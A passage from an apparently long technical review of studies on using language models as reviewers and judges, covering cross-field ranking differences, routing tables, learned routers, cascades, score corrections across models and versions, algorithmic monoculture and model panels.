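Their F of 210.7 for the difference between models is more informative. Each combination of model and area has only one correlation, so the divisor in that F includes both the interaction and chance. If the seven areas are treated as equally large, the variance between models is about (210.7 − 1) / 7 = 30 times the remaining variance, which makes the standard deviation between models about 5.5 times the remaining one. Two nearly tied models could still change places from area to area, but a model well ahead would almost never lose its lead. Qin and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, partly because all four models rated the same papers.

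All four models made some of the same errors, so changing the model would not remove them. After Qin and colleagues matched each model's ratings to the human average and spread, all four still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low on a ten-point scale. All four were also more generous than human reviewers towards papers with long titles, relative to papers with short ones. The difference between the third with the longest titles and the third with the shortest was 0.74 to 0.91 points, after adjustment for the papers' authors, content and other features.

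There is less evidence from more distant disciplines. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings with human ratings in artificial intelligence, natural sciences, engineering and social sciences. Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest average error in all four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o came in between, in the same order in every discipline except one, where they tied.

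All eight values for natural sciences and engineering are multiples of one third, such as 2.33 and 5.67, which suggests that each discipline contributed only about three papers. The measure also penalises lenient models, however well they distinguish good papers from bad. The study shows no sign of a crossover, but these limitations made it very unlikely to detect one. Its models date from 2025, and the DeepSeek model received only text, while the others also received the papers' figures.

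A model's generosity seems to vary by field. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Llama 3.3 70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than people did on average, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. The gaps between models and people were often larger for papers on machine-learning systems and causal reasoning than for those on neuroscience or reinforcement learning, and the pattern differed from model to model. Li and colleagues did not test this interaction between model and field. If it is real, an editor may need a separate cut-off for each field, as with any difference in leniency.

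### Different qualities of a paper review

Review systems change places much more clearly when the comparison is between qualities of a review. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested five automated reviewing systems on 1,000 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each system is a complete product with its own prompts or specially trained model. The study scored how well the reviews supported their criticisms with evidence, whether earlier literature backed their statements about novelty, how many serious flaws they found and how constructive they were:

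| | Depth | Novelty | Critical flaws found | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.494 | 0.787 | 0.343 | 0.566 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.484 | 0.784 | 0.240 | 0.527 |
| DeepReview | 0.483 | 0.759 | 0.332 | 0.634 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.377 | 0.787 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SEA-E | 0.389 | 0.833 | 0.222 | 0.498 |
| TreeReview | 0.359 | 0.811 | 0.272 | 0.485 |

No system leads on every measure. The paper doesn't test whether the ranking reversals are statistically significant, but the published spreads imply standard errors of about 0.01 or less for 1,000 papers. CycleReviewer and DeepReview are therefore tied on depth, while Reviewer2's lead on flaws and DeepReview's lead on constructiveness are far too large to be due to chance.

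However, the scores may not measure what their names suggest. A flaw counts as true if people or the systems raised it and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted it as valid. A system that raises many points has more chances to match the list of true flaws, and the score has no penalty for length. The novelty score checks only the claims that a review makes. SEA-E, which ranked first, called the work novel in 79% of its claims, compared with 59% for human reviewers, so its high score may reflect a tendency to agree with authors.

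Even if the scores are accurate, this kind of reversal doesn't help an editor assign papers, because every paper needs to be checked for both flaws and novelty. Phan and colleagues recommend using three of the systems together, each for what it does best. They based this recommendation on the separate scores and did not compare the combination with any single system.

General-purpose models also differ from human reviewers in what they emphasise, but they often differ in the same way. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the criticisms of the 300 ICLR submissions in their study into 14 themes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with other methods, and less often about how much computation a method needs. In the study by Li and colleagues, nearly all of the 12 models criticised unclear writing less often than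 people did. An editor who wants more attention to clarity would probably do better to ask for it in the prompt than to change the model.

### Grants and literature screening

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several medium-sized open models score 142 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council from 1994. The applications and the experts' scores for them are public. On average, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the experts' ranking. Gemma 3 27B, reading only titles and summaries, had the highest correlation with the experts, at 0.33, which is 56% of the correlation between the experts.

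Sandström and Thelwall had too few applications to analyse the council's panels separately, so they could not check whether the best model differed between medical fields.

None of these studies covers screening for systematic reviews, in which researchers decide which of thousands of abstracts to read in full. A finished review supplies the correct decisions, so an evaluator can run the same models on several reviews and treat each topic as a task type.

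Such a test can mislead mainly because topics differ in the share of abstracts that are relevant. Suppose a lenient model keeps 95% of relevant abstracts and 40% of irrelevant ones, and a strict model keeps 70% and 10%. If 60% of the abstracts on a topic are relevant, the lenient model makes the right decision more often, by 81% to 78%. If only 5% are relevant, the strict model is right more often, by 89% to 62%. The ranking reverses although neither model has become better at recognising relevant work. To avoid this, the evaluator can adjust each model's cut-off until it keeps, say, 95% of the relevant abstracts, and then count how many irrelevant ones people would still have to read.

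### Crossover or disagreement

Only the comparison of code with documents shows a change of leader between kinds of input that a team could recognise in advance:

| Groups compared | Study | Does the leader change? | Test of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tutorials | Song | Yes, by F1 | None |
| Code by different authors | Xiang and colleagues | No | Partial |
| Planted bugs and real changes | Kumar and colleagues | No | None |
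| Areas of machine learning | Qin and colleagues | No sign of it | Tukey's test only |
| Scientific disciplines | Gao and colleagues | No | None |
| Qualities of a paper review | Phan and colleagues | Yes, but not by type of paper | None |

The other three studies show only that models' ratings or priorities differ. It is therefore plausible but unproven that models rank differently on code than on documents. For research papers, the evidence leans towards using one model across fields.

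None of these studies repeats its comparison on the newer models released since. Xiang and colleagues tested later versions of Song's two main reviewers, and Claude again did better on code. They did not test documents. Claude's weakness on documents in Song's experiment could have disappeared with the next release, or it could apply only to documents that Claude wrote.

A team that already uses one model to review code and reports can therefore start by testing one or two other models on reports by its usual authors. If one of them is clearly better on those reports, the team should next compare it with the current model on code, because it may be better for both kinds of review.

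## Sending each task type to a different model

A team that has found one model better at reviewing code and another better at reviewing reports can use a lookup table to assign each task type to the better model. This is the simplest form of routing. A more complex router estimates from each input's text how well every model would do. A cascade runs a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

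Research on this problem predates language models. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described how to choose an algorithm from measurable features of the problem. FrugalGPT (2023) popularised cascades of commercial language models. In 2024 RouteLLM trained routers on preferences between models' answers, and RouterBench gave researchers a shared set of results for comparing routers.

### Building a lookup table

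The team starts from the quality scores of its crossed comparison.

1. *Write a rule for each type.* The rule uses something that software can read before the review, such as a file extension or the form through which the document arrived. Inputs that fit no rule go to the best single model.

2. *Choose and test on separate halves.* As in the decision rule given earlier, the team picks the models on one half of the inputs, scores them on the other, then swaps the halves. All runs on one input stay in the same half, and so do closely related inputs, such as two drafts of one report. If the team has set a tolerance in advance, it can take the cheapest model within that tolerance of the best.

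3. *Refit on all the data.* If the average gain is large enough, the team builds the final table from all the inputs. It records the model versions, prompts and prices, because a change in any of them can change the best choice.

Suppose model A is the best single model and the only open question is which model should review reports. On the first half of the data, model B leads by 0.9 points on reports, so the table assigns reports to B. On the second half, B trails by 0.3, so the table loses 0.3 points per report. When the halves swap roles, the team chooses A for reports and gains nothing. The average is a loss of 0.15 points per report. If the team had chosen and scored on all the data at once, it would have reported a gain of 0.3.

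There is a limit to what any table can achieve with a given set of types. For pass-or-fail scores, Shihab and colleagues write this limit as

sum over types of [the highest value, among the models, of share of inputs × success rate].

They also show how to calculate a confidence interval for the possible gain. If even the interval's upper end is too small to matter, the team can stop working on a table with those task types. A different way of dividing the inputs might still help.

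### When sorting errors cancel the gain

In the first worked table, model A averaged 7.5 on code and 4.5 on reports, and model B averaged 4.5 on code and 7.5 on reports. For a workload that is 90% code and 10% reports, using A alone averages 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 7.2, while sending every code task to A and every report to B averages 7.5.

Now suppose a classifier sorts the inputs and is right 90% of the time on each type. Out of 100 inputs:

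| | Sent to A | Sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 code changes | 81, scoring 7.5 | 9, scoring 4.5 |
| 10 reports | 1, scoring 4.5 | 9, scoring 7.5 |

The classifier sends 18 inputs to B, nine reports and nine code changes. B's reviews score three points higher than A's on each report but three points lower on each code change, so the average is again 7.2 and adding the second model brings no improvement.

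In general, the gain over using A alone is

share of reports × B's lead on reports × share of reports recognised
− share of code × A's lead on code × share of code mistaken for reports.

Suppose each model leads by the same margin on its stronger task type, and the classifier is equally accurate on both types. Routing then beats using the better model alone only if the classifier's error rate is lower than the rarer type's share of the workload. Routing with the same classifier would gain 1.2 points if half the workload were reports.

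A team can also make the classifier more cautious about sending work to B. If it recognised 70% of the reports and mistook 1% of the code for reports, the gain would be 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.18 points, more than half the gain from perfect routing. The best rule is to use B only when the probability that the input is a report exceeds A's lead on code divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on reports. If the leads are equal, the threshold is 50%. If A leads by 1.5 points on code and B leads by 0.6 on reports, the threshold is 71%.

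File extensions separate most code from most reports with almost no error, so this calculation seldom rules out the simplest tables. It matters when telling types apart takes judgement, as with routine and risky code changes, and whenever a language model does the sorting.

### Lee's table of 21 choices

Lee tested 14 models on 294 questions. Choosing a model for each task type gained 21 of the 29 questions that routing could gain, and seven of the other eight were coding questions. Choosing a model for each of the 21 combinations of task type and language gained only two more.

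Lee then changed some of the choices to save money:

| Policy | Correct in both runs | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 | $7.69 |
| Top scorer for each task type and language | 268 | $6.72 |
| The same, with a cheaper model for Hindi coding | 267 | $3.37 |
| Lee's final table | 262 | $3.33 |
| The final table, with all coding sent to Grok 4.3 | 259 | $0.51 |

On the 14 Hindi coding questions, Claude Fable 5 got one more right than Grok 4.3 but cost $3.45, compared with $0.09 for Grok. Claude led in only one of the two runs, so Lee gave those questions to Grok. Lee did the same for the other task types, choosing the cheaper model whenever a more expensive one led by a single question and did not lead in both runs.

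This changed five more choices, losing five correct answers to save less than four cents. Lee argues that a rule should apply to every case it fits, because making exceptions after seeing the results is a way to pick favourable results. The argument is sound, but a rule that required a minimum saving would have avoided losing correct answers for so little money.

The figure of 262 correct answers is optimistic because Lee had no separate test questions, and the 14 questions behind each choice of model were too few to split usefully. If 14 equally good models each had an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly, the best of them would still score about 98% on 14 questions. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes this effect smaller, but the table's 17-question lead over Opus would very probably shrink on new questions.

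The difference in cost is far larger than the variation between runs, but using Opus as the baseline favors routing. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 244 questions correctly, one fewer than Opus, and its list prices are 15% of Opus's. A team could have had much of the saving by switching to a single cheaper model, without a routing table.

The last row of Lee's results supports the same conclusion. Sending all coding to Grok gave three fewer correct answers, a difference within the noise, and cut the cost by another 85%. Using Claude Fable 5 for 14 Korean coding questions accounted for 88% of the final table's cost.

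Such a table also needs upkeep. Only 5 of the 21 chosen models had the sole highest score in their group, and most of the others were chosen on price. Lee counts 16 choices that could change if certain prices change, including temporary introductory prices. Adding or removing a model means checking all 21 choices again.

### Predicting each model's success

A lookup table sends every report to the same model, while a router can send two reports to different models. The router first converts the input text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A nearest-neighbour router then finds the most similar past inputs and picks the model that did best on them. If model A reviewed 12 of the 20 nearest documents well and model B reviewed 15, the router sends the new document to B. A learned router instead uses a trained formula to estimate each model's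 chance of success from the embedding.

Both kinds can account for price. Suppose a good review is worth $5 to the team. Model A has an 80% chance of producing one and costs $0.40, so its expected value is 0.80 × 5 − 0.40 = $3.60. Model B has a 76% chance and costs $0.05, which gives $3.75, so the router picks B.

Some routers use human-readable features. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) describes each prompt by its task type, apparent difficulty, expected answer format and similar properties. On RouterBench, whose models date from 2023, its router scored 84.3% at about a third of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4, the best single model, scored 81.2%. A cheaper setting of the router scored 79.4% at about a twelfth of GPT-4's cost.

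More elaborate routing methods have made surprisingly little difference. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five on each benchmark were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average. A nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the highest-scoring method. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle.

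The study's explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good in general. On hard questions, which few models answered correctly, the routers it examined chose each model about as often as on all questions. They still favoured the strongest models, although correct answers were spread more evenly across models. These hard questions made up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Some of the routers' failures on these questions are probably unavoidable, because lucky answers are most common where only one or two models were right.

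Good routers also got similar results despite choosing different models. Some pairs of routers disagreed about which model to use on up to 70% of questions, but when they disagreed, each router made the better choice about as often as the other.

The researchers gave eight routers 13 times as many training questions, used a larger embedding model, and trained that model for routing. Accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average and was still 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the same data and larger model, but no routing-specific training, did equally well. The study suggests that better routing may require seeing part of a model's answer first.

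A shortage of reliable examples is another obstacle. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five routing policies for agents that browse websites. The policies chose how to show the page to the agent, for example as text or as a screenshot, rather than which model to use. None reliably beat always using one well-chosen format.

When Wei and colleagues repeated a format on the same tasks, about half the outcomes changed on tasks that more than one format had solved, compared with 2.9% on the others. The examples a router would learn from were therefore the least stable. The agents also failed most tasks, which left few successes to learn from. Wei and colleagues expect routing to work better with stronger agents.

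A review team is likely to have the same shortage. The smaller training set in *The Routing Plateau* contained 23,027 questions, while a team that pays experts to grade reviews may have a few dozen documents of each type.

### Routers compared with a table

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers on two groups of models. One contained 20 small models and the other 13 leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained the routers on 70% of the questions, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with five random splits:

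| Average score | Small models, 15 datasets | Leading models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.01% | 65.96% |
| Best router | 71.94% | 68.58% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% | 69.16% |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 85.66% |

The third row shows a lookup table with one entry per dataset. It beat the best router in both groups, but the comparison somewhat favours the lookup table because Li and colleagues chose its entries using the test scores. The routers had no dataset labels, so part of their task was to identify each question's dataset. A team that already knows whether a document is code or a report doesn't need a router to identify its type.

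The gain from the table was also very uneven across datasets. With the leading models, GPT-5 was best on seven of the ten datasets, so the whole 3.2-point gain came from the other three. More than half came from SWE-Bench, where models fix problems in real software projects and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3%, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 came tenth of 13 on SWE-Bench but first on the benchmark's other coding test. How the evaluators ran that test may therefore explain part of the difference. A team that finds a similar gap in its own results should check the prompts and tools before giving the work to another model.

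Not every router beat the best single model. RouterDC, a trained router, averaged 61.33% with the small models, nearly seven points below the best of them. OpenRouter's commercial router, which used its own pool of models including GPT-5, averaged 49.67% on the nine datasets it could be tested on, while GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6% on them.

Some of the higher router scores may also contain an error. The cheapest setting of the router GraphRouter cost almost exactly as much on every dataset as using Qwen3-235B alone, which suggests that it nearly always chose that model. Its scores were within about a point of Qwen's on nine datasets, but on the tenth, ArenaHard, it scored 85.1% and Qwen scored 74.2%. A router that nearly always uses Qwen's answers can't score that much higher than Qwen, so the two ArenaHard scores are probably not comparable. The best router in the table above, Avengers-Pro,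 shows no sign of this problem.

### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade needs a way to tell when the cheap model's answer isn't good enough. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, which is available at no extra cost if the provider reports it.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested nine such signals with eight models on five benchmarks. For each budget, Bouchard chose the models and cut-offs on one part of the data and scored them on another. Cascades of two models beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average.

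That average covers many budgets, including ones too small for the strongest models, so it doesn't show that a cascade beats the best model when the budget is unlimited. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points, and in 118 of 135 comparisons it added nothing or made the result worse.

Bouchard explains that a good signal may still be of little use, because escalation helps only if the first model is wrong and the next one is right. A signal that mainly measures how hard the question is will trigger escalation on many questions that both models get wrong. In simulations, a signal that reflected only the current model's mistakes made a third model useful on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit did not persist when an equally accurate signal also reflected shared difficulty.

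Other signals require extra calls. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, ran a small model ten times on each question and called a larger one when the ten answers disagreed in meaning. On school arithmetic problems, this was up to nine points more accurate than escalating the same number of questions at random. But the ten runs cost money even when the cascade keeps the small model's answer. If one call to the large model costs g times as much as one call to the small model, the average cost per question is

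number of small-model runs + share escalated × g.

If the large model costs 10 times as much per run as the small one (g = 10) and 30% of inputs are escalated, a cascade with one small-model run per input costs 1 + 3 = 4, compared with 10 for calling the large model every time. With ten small-model runs, the cascade costs 10 + 3 = 13, which is more than using the large model alone. At the same escalation rate, the ten-run cascade saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as the small one.

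Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend comparing any signal with a simple measure of difficulty. On a set of invented arithmetic problems, their signal looked excellent, but counting the digits and operations in the question worked just as well. A team could run the same check using document length or the number of files in a code change.

Cascades suit reviews less well than questions with short answers. A model that misses a serious error may return a confident review with no findings, which looks the same as a correct review of a sound document. Before relying on a cascade, a team should test the cascade's signal on documents with known errors and count how many missed errors it catches.

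### Better quality or lower cost

Lee and Li et al. both found that most of the usable gain in accuracy comes from broad differences between task types.

Shihab and colleagues found small gains, which fits this explanation because their routers had to beat the best model for each benchmark. A nearest-neighbour router did so by only 0.1 points on average.

One exception is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which Avengers-Pro scored 57.6% and the best single model 54.5%. Differences between models can therefore be predictable even within one kind of work, and a team with enough data can look for them. None of these benchmarks tests document review, so the size of the gain for reviewing is unknown.

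The evidence that routing saves money is stronger. In *LLMRouterBench*, Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5's average accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. At another setting, it scored 60.4% for $14.44, while GPT-5 scored 66.0% for $125.60. Wang's video router also worked mainly when it had to predict whether a cheap setting would be good enough.

One reason is that prices often differ by a factor of ten or more, while the differences in quality are much smaller. Suppose model A costs $1 per review and a cheaper model costs $0.10. The cheaper model is as good as A on routine code changes, which are half the workload, and two points worse on the rest. A classifier that sends routine changes to the cheaper model and the rest to A, and is right 90% of the time on each half, would cut the average cost per review from $1 to $0.55 and lower average quality by 0.1 points. In the earlier example, a classifier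 with the same accuracy gained nothing, because each mistake lost as much as a correct choice gained.

The saving also has to cover the cost of maintaining the system. Lee's final table saved $4.36 on 294 questions compared with Opus, or about 1.5 cents a question. At a thousand questions a month, the saving would be $15, which would not cover the time needed to retest the models when prices change. Reviews of long documents cost more than short questions, so a team should repeat this calculation with its own bills and compare against the cheapest single model that meets its standard.

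Most review teams therefore need no more than a routing table with two or three rows. A learned router makes sense for an organisation that already has thousands of scored reviews and spends enough on reviews that saving a third would pay for the engineering.

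## What is lost when several models share the reviewing

Routing has two drawbacks that don't show up in a comparison of average quality. Scores from different models may not be comparable, and each extra model needs its own prompts, tests and monitoring. Using one model for everything also has a hidden drawback, because if the model overlooks a certain kind of error, it will do so in every document. A third option is a panel, in which several models review every input.

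### Ranking scores from different models

Suppose a funder divides its applications between models A and B and accepts those that score at least 7 out of 10. B scores the same application one point lower on average. If both models' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and A's mean is 6, A would pass 25% of all applications and B 9%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on submissions to ICLR 2026, where a GPT reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1. Human reviewers averaged 4.3.

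If the funder assigns applications to the models at random, it can compare the two averages and add the difference to B's scores. Routing isn't random, though. If A reviews clinical applications and B reviews laboratory ones, B's lower average could mean that B is stricter or that the laboratory applications are weaker. To find out, the funder needs a common set of applications that both models score, known as anchors:

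| Anchor | Model A | Model B | Model B plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Application 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Application 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Application 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Before the correction, A passes two of the four applications and B passes one. After it, both pass two, but A passes applications 1 and 2 while B passes 2 and 3. Whether applications 1 and 3 pass still depends on which model reviews them. The two models' scores for these applications differ because of the interaction, or because of chance if each score comes from a single run. The correction can't remove either effect because it adds the same number to all of B's scores.

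More anchors would make the correction more precise. The gaps between the models on the four anchors are 3, 1, −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the standard error of the one-point correction is 0.8. With 30 anchors whose gaps vary as much, it would be 0.3, and with 100 it would be 0.16. But the models would disagree about individual applications as much as before.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both effects. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below, a range of 219 points. All twelve had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so comparing only the correlations would not have revealed this range.

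With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored anchors to correct the model's average score, that share fell to 10%, but the share that failed with humans and passed with the model rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the model's decisions still differed from the human ones. Some of those differences may be due to errors in the human scores, which came from essay-marking websites and had no second marker.

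The correction may not carry over to other kinds of work. In Sunkavalli's data, the interaction between model and essay topic accounted for only 1.0% of the variance, and the interaction between model and individual essay accounted for 14.3%. A correction measured on one topic would therefore work reasonably well on another topic in the same exam. But the models' severity relative to human markers shifted by up to 0.84 standard deviations between this exam and a set of American school essays. A team that ranks code and reports together should measure the difference in severity between its models separately for code and for reports.

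With many models, a team can estimate all the corrections at once with a many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the Rasch model described earlier. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* gives the formula for the log-odds of scoring c + 1 rather than c, which in words is

quality of the input − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − difficulty of the step from c to c + 1.

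*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this formula for ratings of summaries. The formula gives each rater a single severity, so it removes average differences between raters but leaves the interaction in the error. It also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as possibly unrealistic.

Even a correction that varies with the score may not help much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemma score the same research proposals. The newer version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation, from proposal to proposal, in the gap between the two versions' scores.

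Differences in how strictly models score matter when inputs reviewed by different models compete for the same money, places or attention. If the two types of input never compete, each can have its own pass mark. A team that uses only the findings is unaffected, since a developer who receives a list of bugs doesn't need to know how strictly another model scores reports.

### Upkeep and new releases

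A team that uses two models has to repeat some of its testing whenever either developer releases a new version, because the new version can do better on average but worse on particular kinds of work.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two model updates on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with ten runs per question. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. By Cacioli's count, Llama improved reliably on 11.0% of the questions and got reliably worse on 10.3%. For Qwen, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%.

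Cacioli counted a change as reliable if it was more than 1.96 times its standard error, a method clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. But Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in each comparison, and it is too small for questions that a model gets right about half the time. If a model's chance of success stayed at exactly 50%, two sets of ten runs would show a "reliable" change half the time. This can't explain many of Qwen's changes, because half of the questions counted as changed moved by at least nine answers out of ten. The Llama evidence is weaker, partly because the paper's counts of changed questions are inconsistent (426 in one place, but gains and losses totaling 591 in another).

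The losses also fell in different subjects. Llama 3.1 had a net loss in physics and Qwen 3 had one in law, while each had a net gain in the other three subjects. Cacioli's test shows that the change differed between subjects, but it doesn't establish a real decline in either physics or law. In law, Qwen had four gains for every five losses, which could be due to chance. All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so turnover in leading models could be quite different.

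A change of this kind can remove the reason for splitting the work between models. In the earlier example, A led by 1.5 points on code and B led by 0.6 on reports. Suppose a new version of B scores 1.3 points higher on code and 0.7 lower on reports. Its average on an even mix of the two rises by 0.3 points, but it now trails A by 0.2 on code and 0.1 on reports, so the team no longer has a reason to use it.

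Model updates also change severity. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the severity of every pair differed by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. A school that moved to version 4.6 between two years would see a large drop in scores even if its pupils wrote equally well. Scoring 20 anchor essays with both the old and new versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

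An update can also make a model useless for reviewing one kind of work. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new version gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few reviews might not have noticed the problem. On 48 pieces of code, the new version scored more leniently than the old one but still separated good work from bad. A team that used this model to review both proposals and code would need to test it on both.

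Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a team adopts a new version:

| Problem with the new version | Sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer separate good work from bad | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed inputs are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use it |
| The order of the inputs has changed | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
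| Only the level has changed | More than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions differ | Correct the scores |

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two more pairs of models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of decisions on the anchors changed, and the test indicated that a correction was needed. The test correctly identified the problem, but on a larger set of proposals the correction only reduced the share of changed decisions from 33% to 19%.

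A team with one model faces all of this too, but less often. It can ignore other developers' releases until it wants to change models, whereas a team that routes has to follow several developers. But a tested second model is useful when the first becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before the English essays. A team that lost its only review model this way would have to choose and test a replacement in a hurry.

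### One model's blind spots

Algorithmic monoculture is the dependence of many decisions on the same algorithm, a risk that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed in 2021. Baumann and colleagues apply the idea to peer review, arguing that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out because different people make different ones, while a single model repeats the same mistake on every paper.

Routing by type does little about a model's blind spots. Suppose 100 reports contain the same kind of error, which model A always misses and model B always finds. If the routing table sends all the reports to A, every error is missed, even though B reviews other work. If the team splits the reports between the models at random, B finds about 50 of the errors, and someone may notice the pattern and check the rest. A panel of both models finds all 100. Routing limits a blind spot to one type of work, but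 each input still gets only one review.

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that models may be becoming less independent as they improve.

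Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model for the same job, the same 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion, and some of the applicants who still got no interview may have been unsuitable.

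But less exclusion did not make everyone better off. When Kim and colleagues let each firm hire one person and each applicant take one job, the applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more when all firms used the same model, because a few strong applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Firms benefited more from accuracy than from variety. They hired the most suitable people when they used the latest model from each AI company, although those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did.

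Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to see where the similarity between models comes from. Each model chose between two applicants for a job. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Some of this increase came from shared good judgement, since post-training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs. But eight of the ten became less favourable to older applicants, and after post-training the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Using models from ten developers did not protect applicants from a bias that most of the models had learned.

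AI reviews of research papers are also more alike than human ones. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar the wording and content of reviews were, on a scale where 1 is identical. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 when AI systems wrote them and 0.81 when people did. Some of the similarity among AI reviews is stylistic, because models reuse stock phrases. For example, a question about how the method handles something appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The difference between AI and human reviews was larger when the comparison covered only criticisms and questions, so it isn't confined to the summaries.

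The same study shows that a flaw can affect several models at once. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 papers without adding any results. The rewritten versions scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and scores rose with all three reviewer models. An author could therefore exploit this without knowing which model will review the paper.

When one model does all the reviewing, its repeated mistakes are easier to find. If people check 50 reports and find that the model never questions sample sizes, the team can add an instruction to the prompt and correct the problem in every review. With several models, the team has to look for each one's weaknesses separately.

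### What a panel adds

A panel gives every input the same set of reviewers, so no applicant's score depends on which model read the application. Averaging the panel's scores also reduces any one model's effect on the result. The average variance shares from the earnings-call study (34.4% for inputs, 33.4% for models and 32.2% for the remainder) indicate the size of this reduction.

For ranking, reliability is the generalizability coefficient described earlier. Severity cancels out, so only the remainder counts as error, and averaging n models divides it by n:

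reliability for ranking = 34.4 ÷ (34.4 + 32.2/n).

For absolute scores, differences in severity count as error too:

reliability for absolute scores = 34.4 ÷ (34.4 + 33.4/n + 32.2/n).

| Models on the panel | Ranking | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

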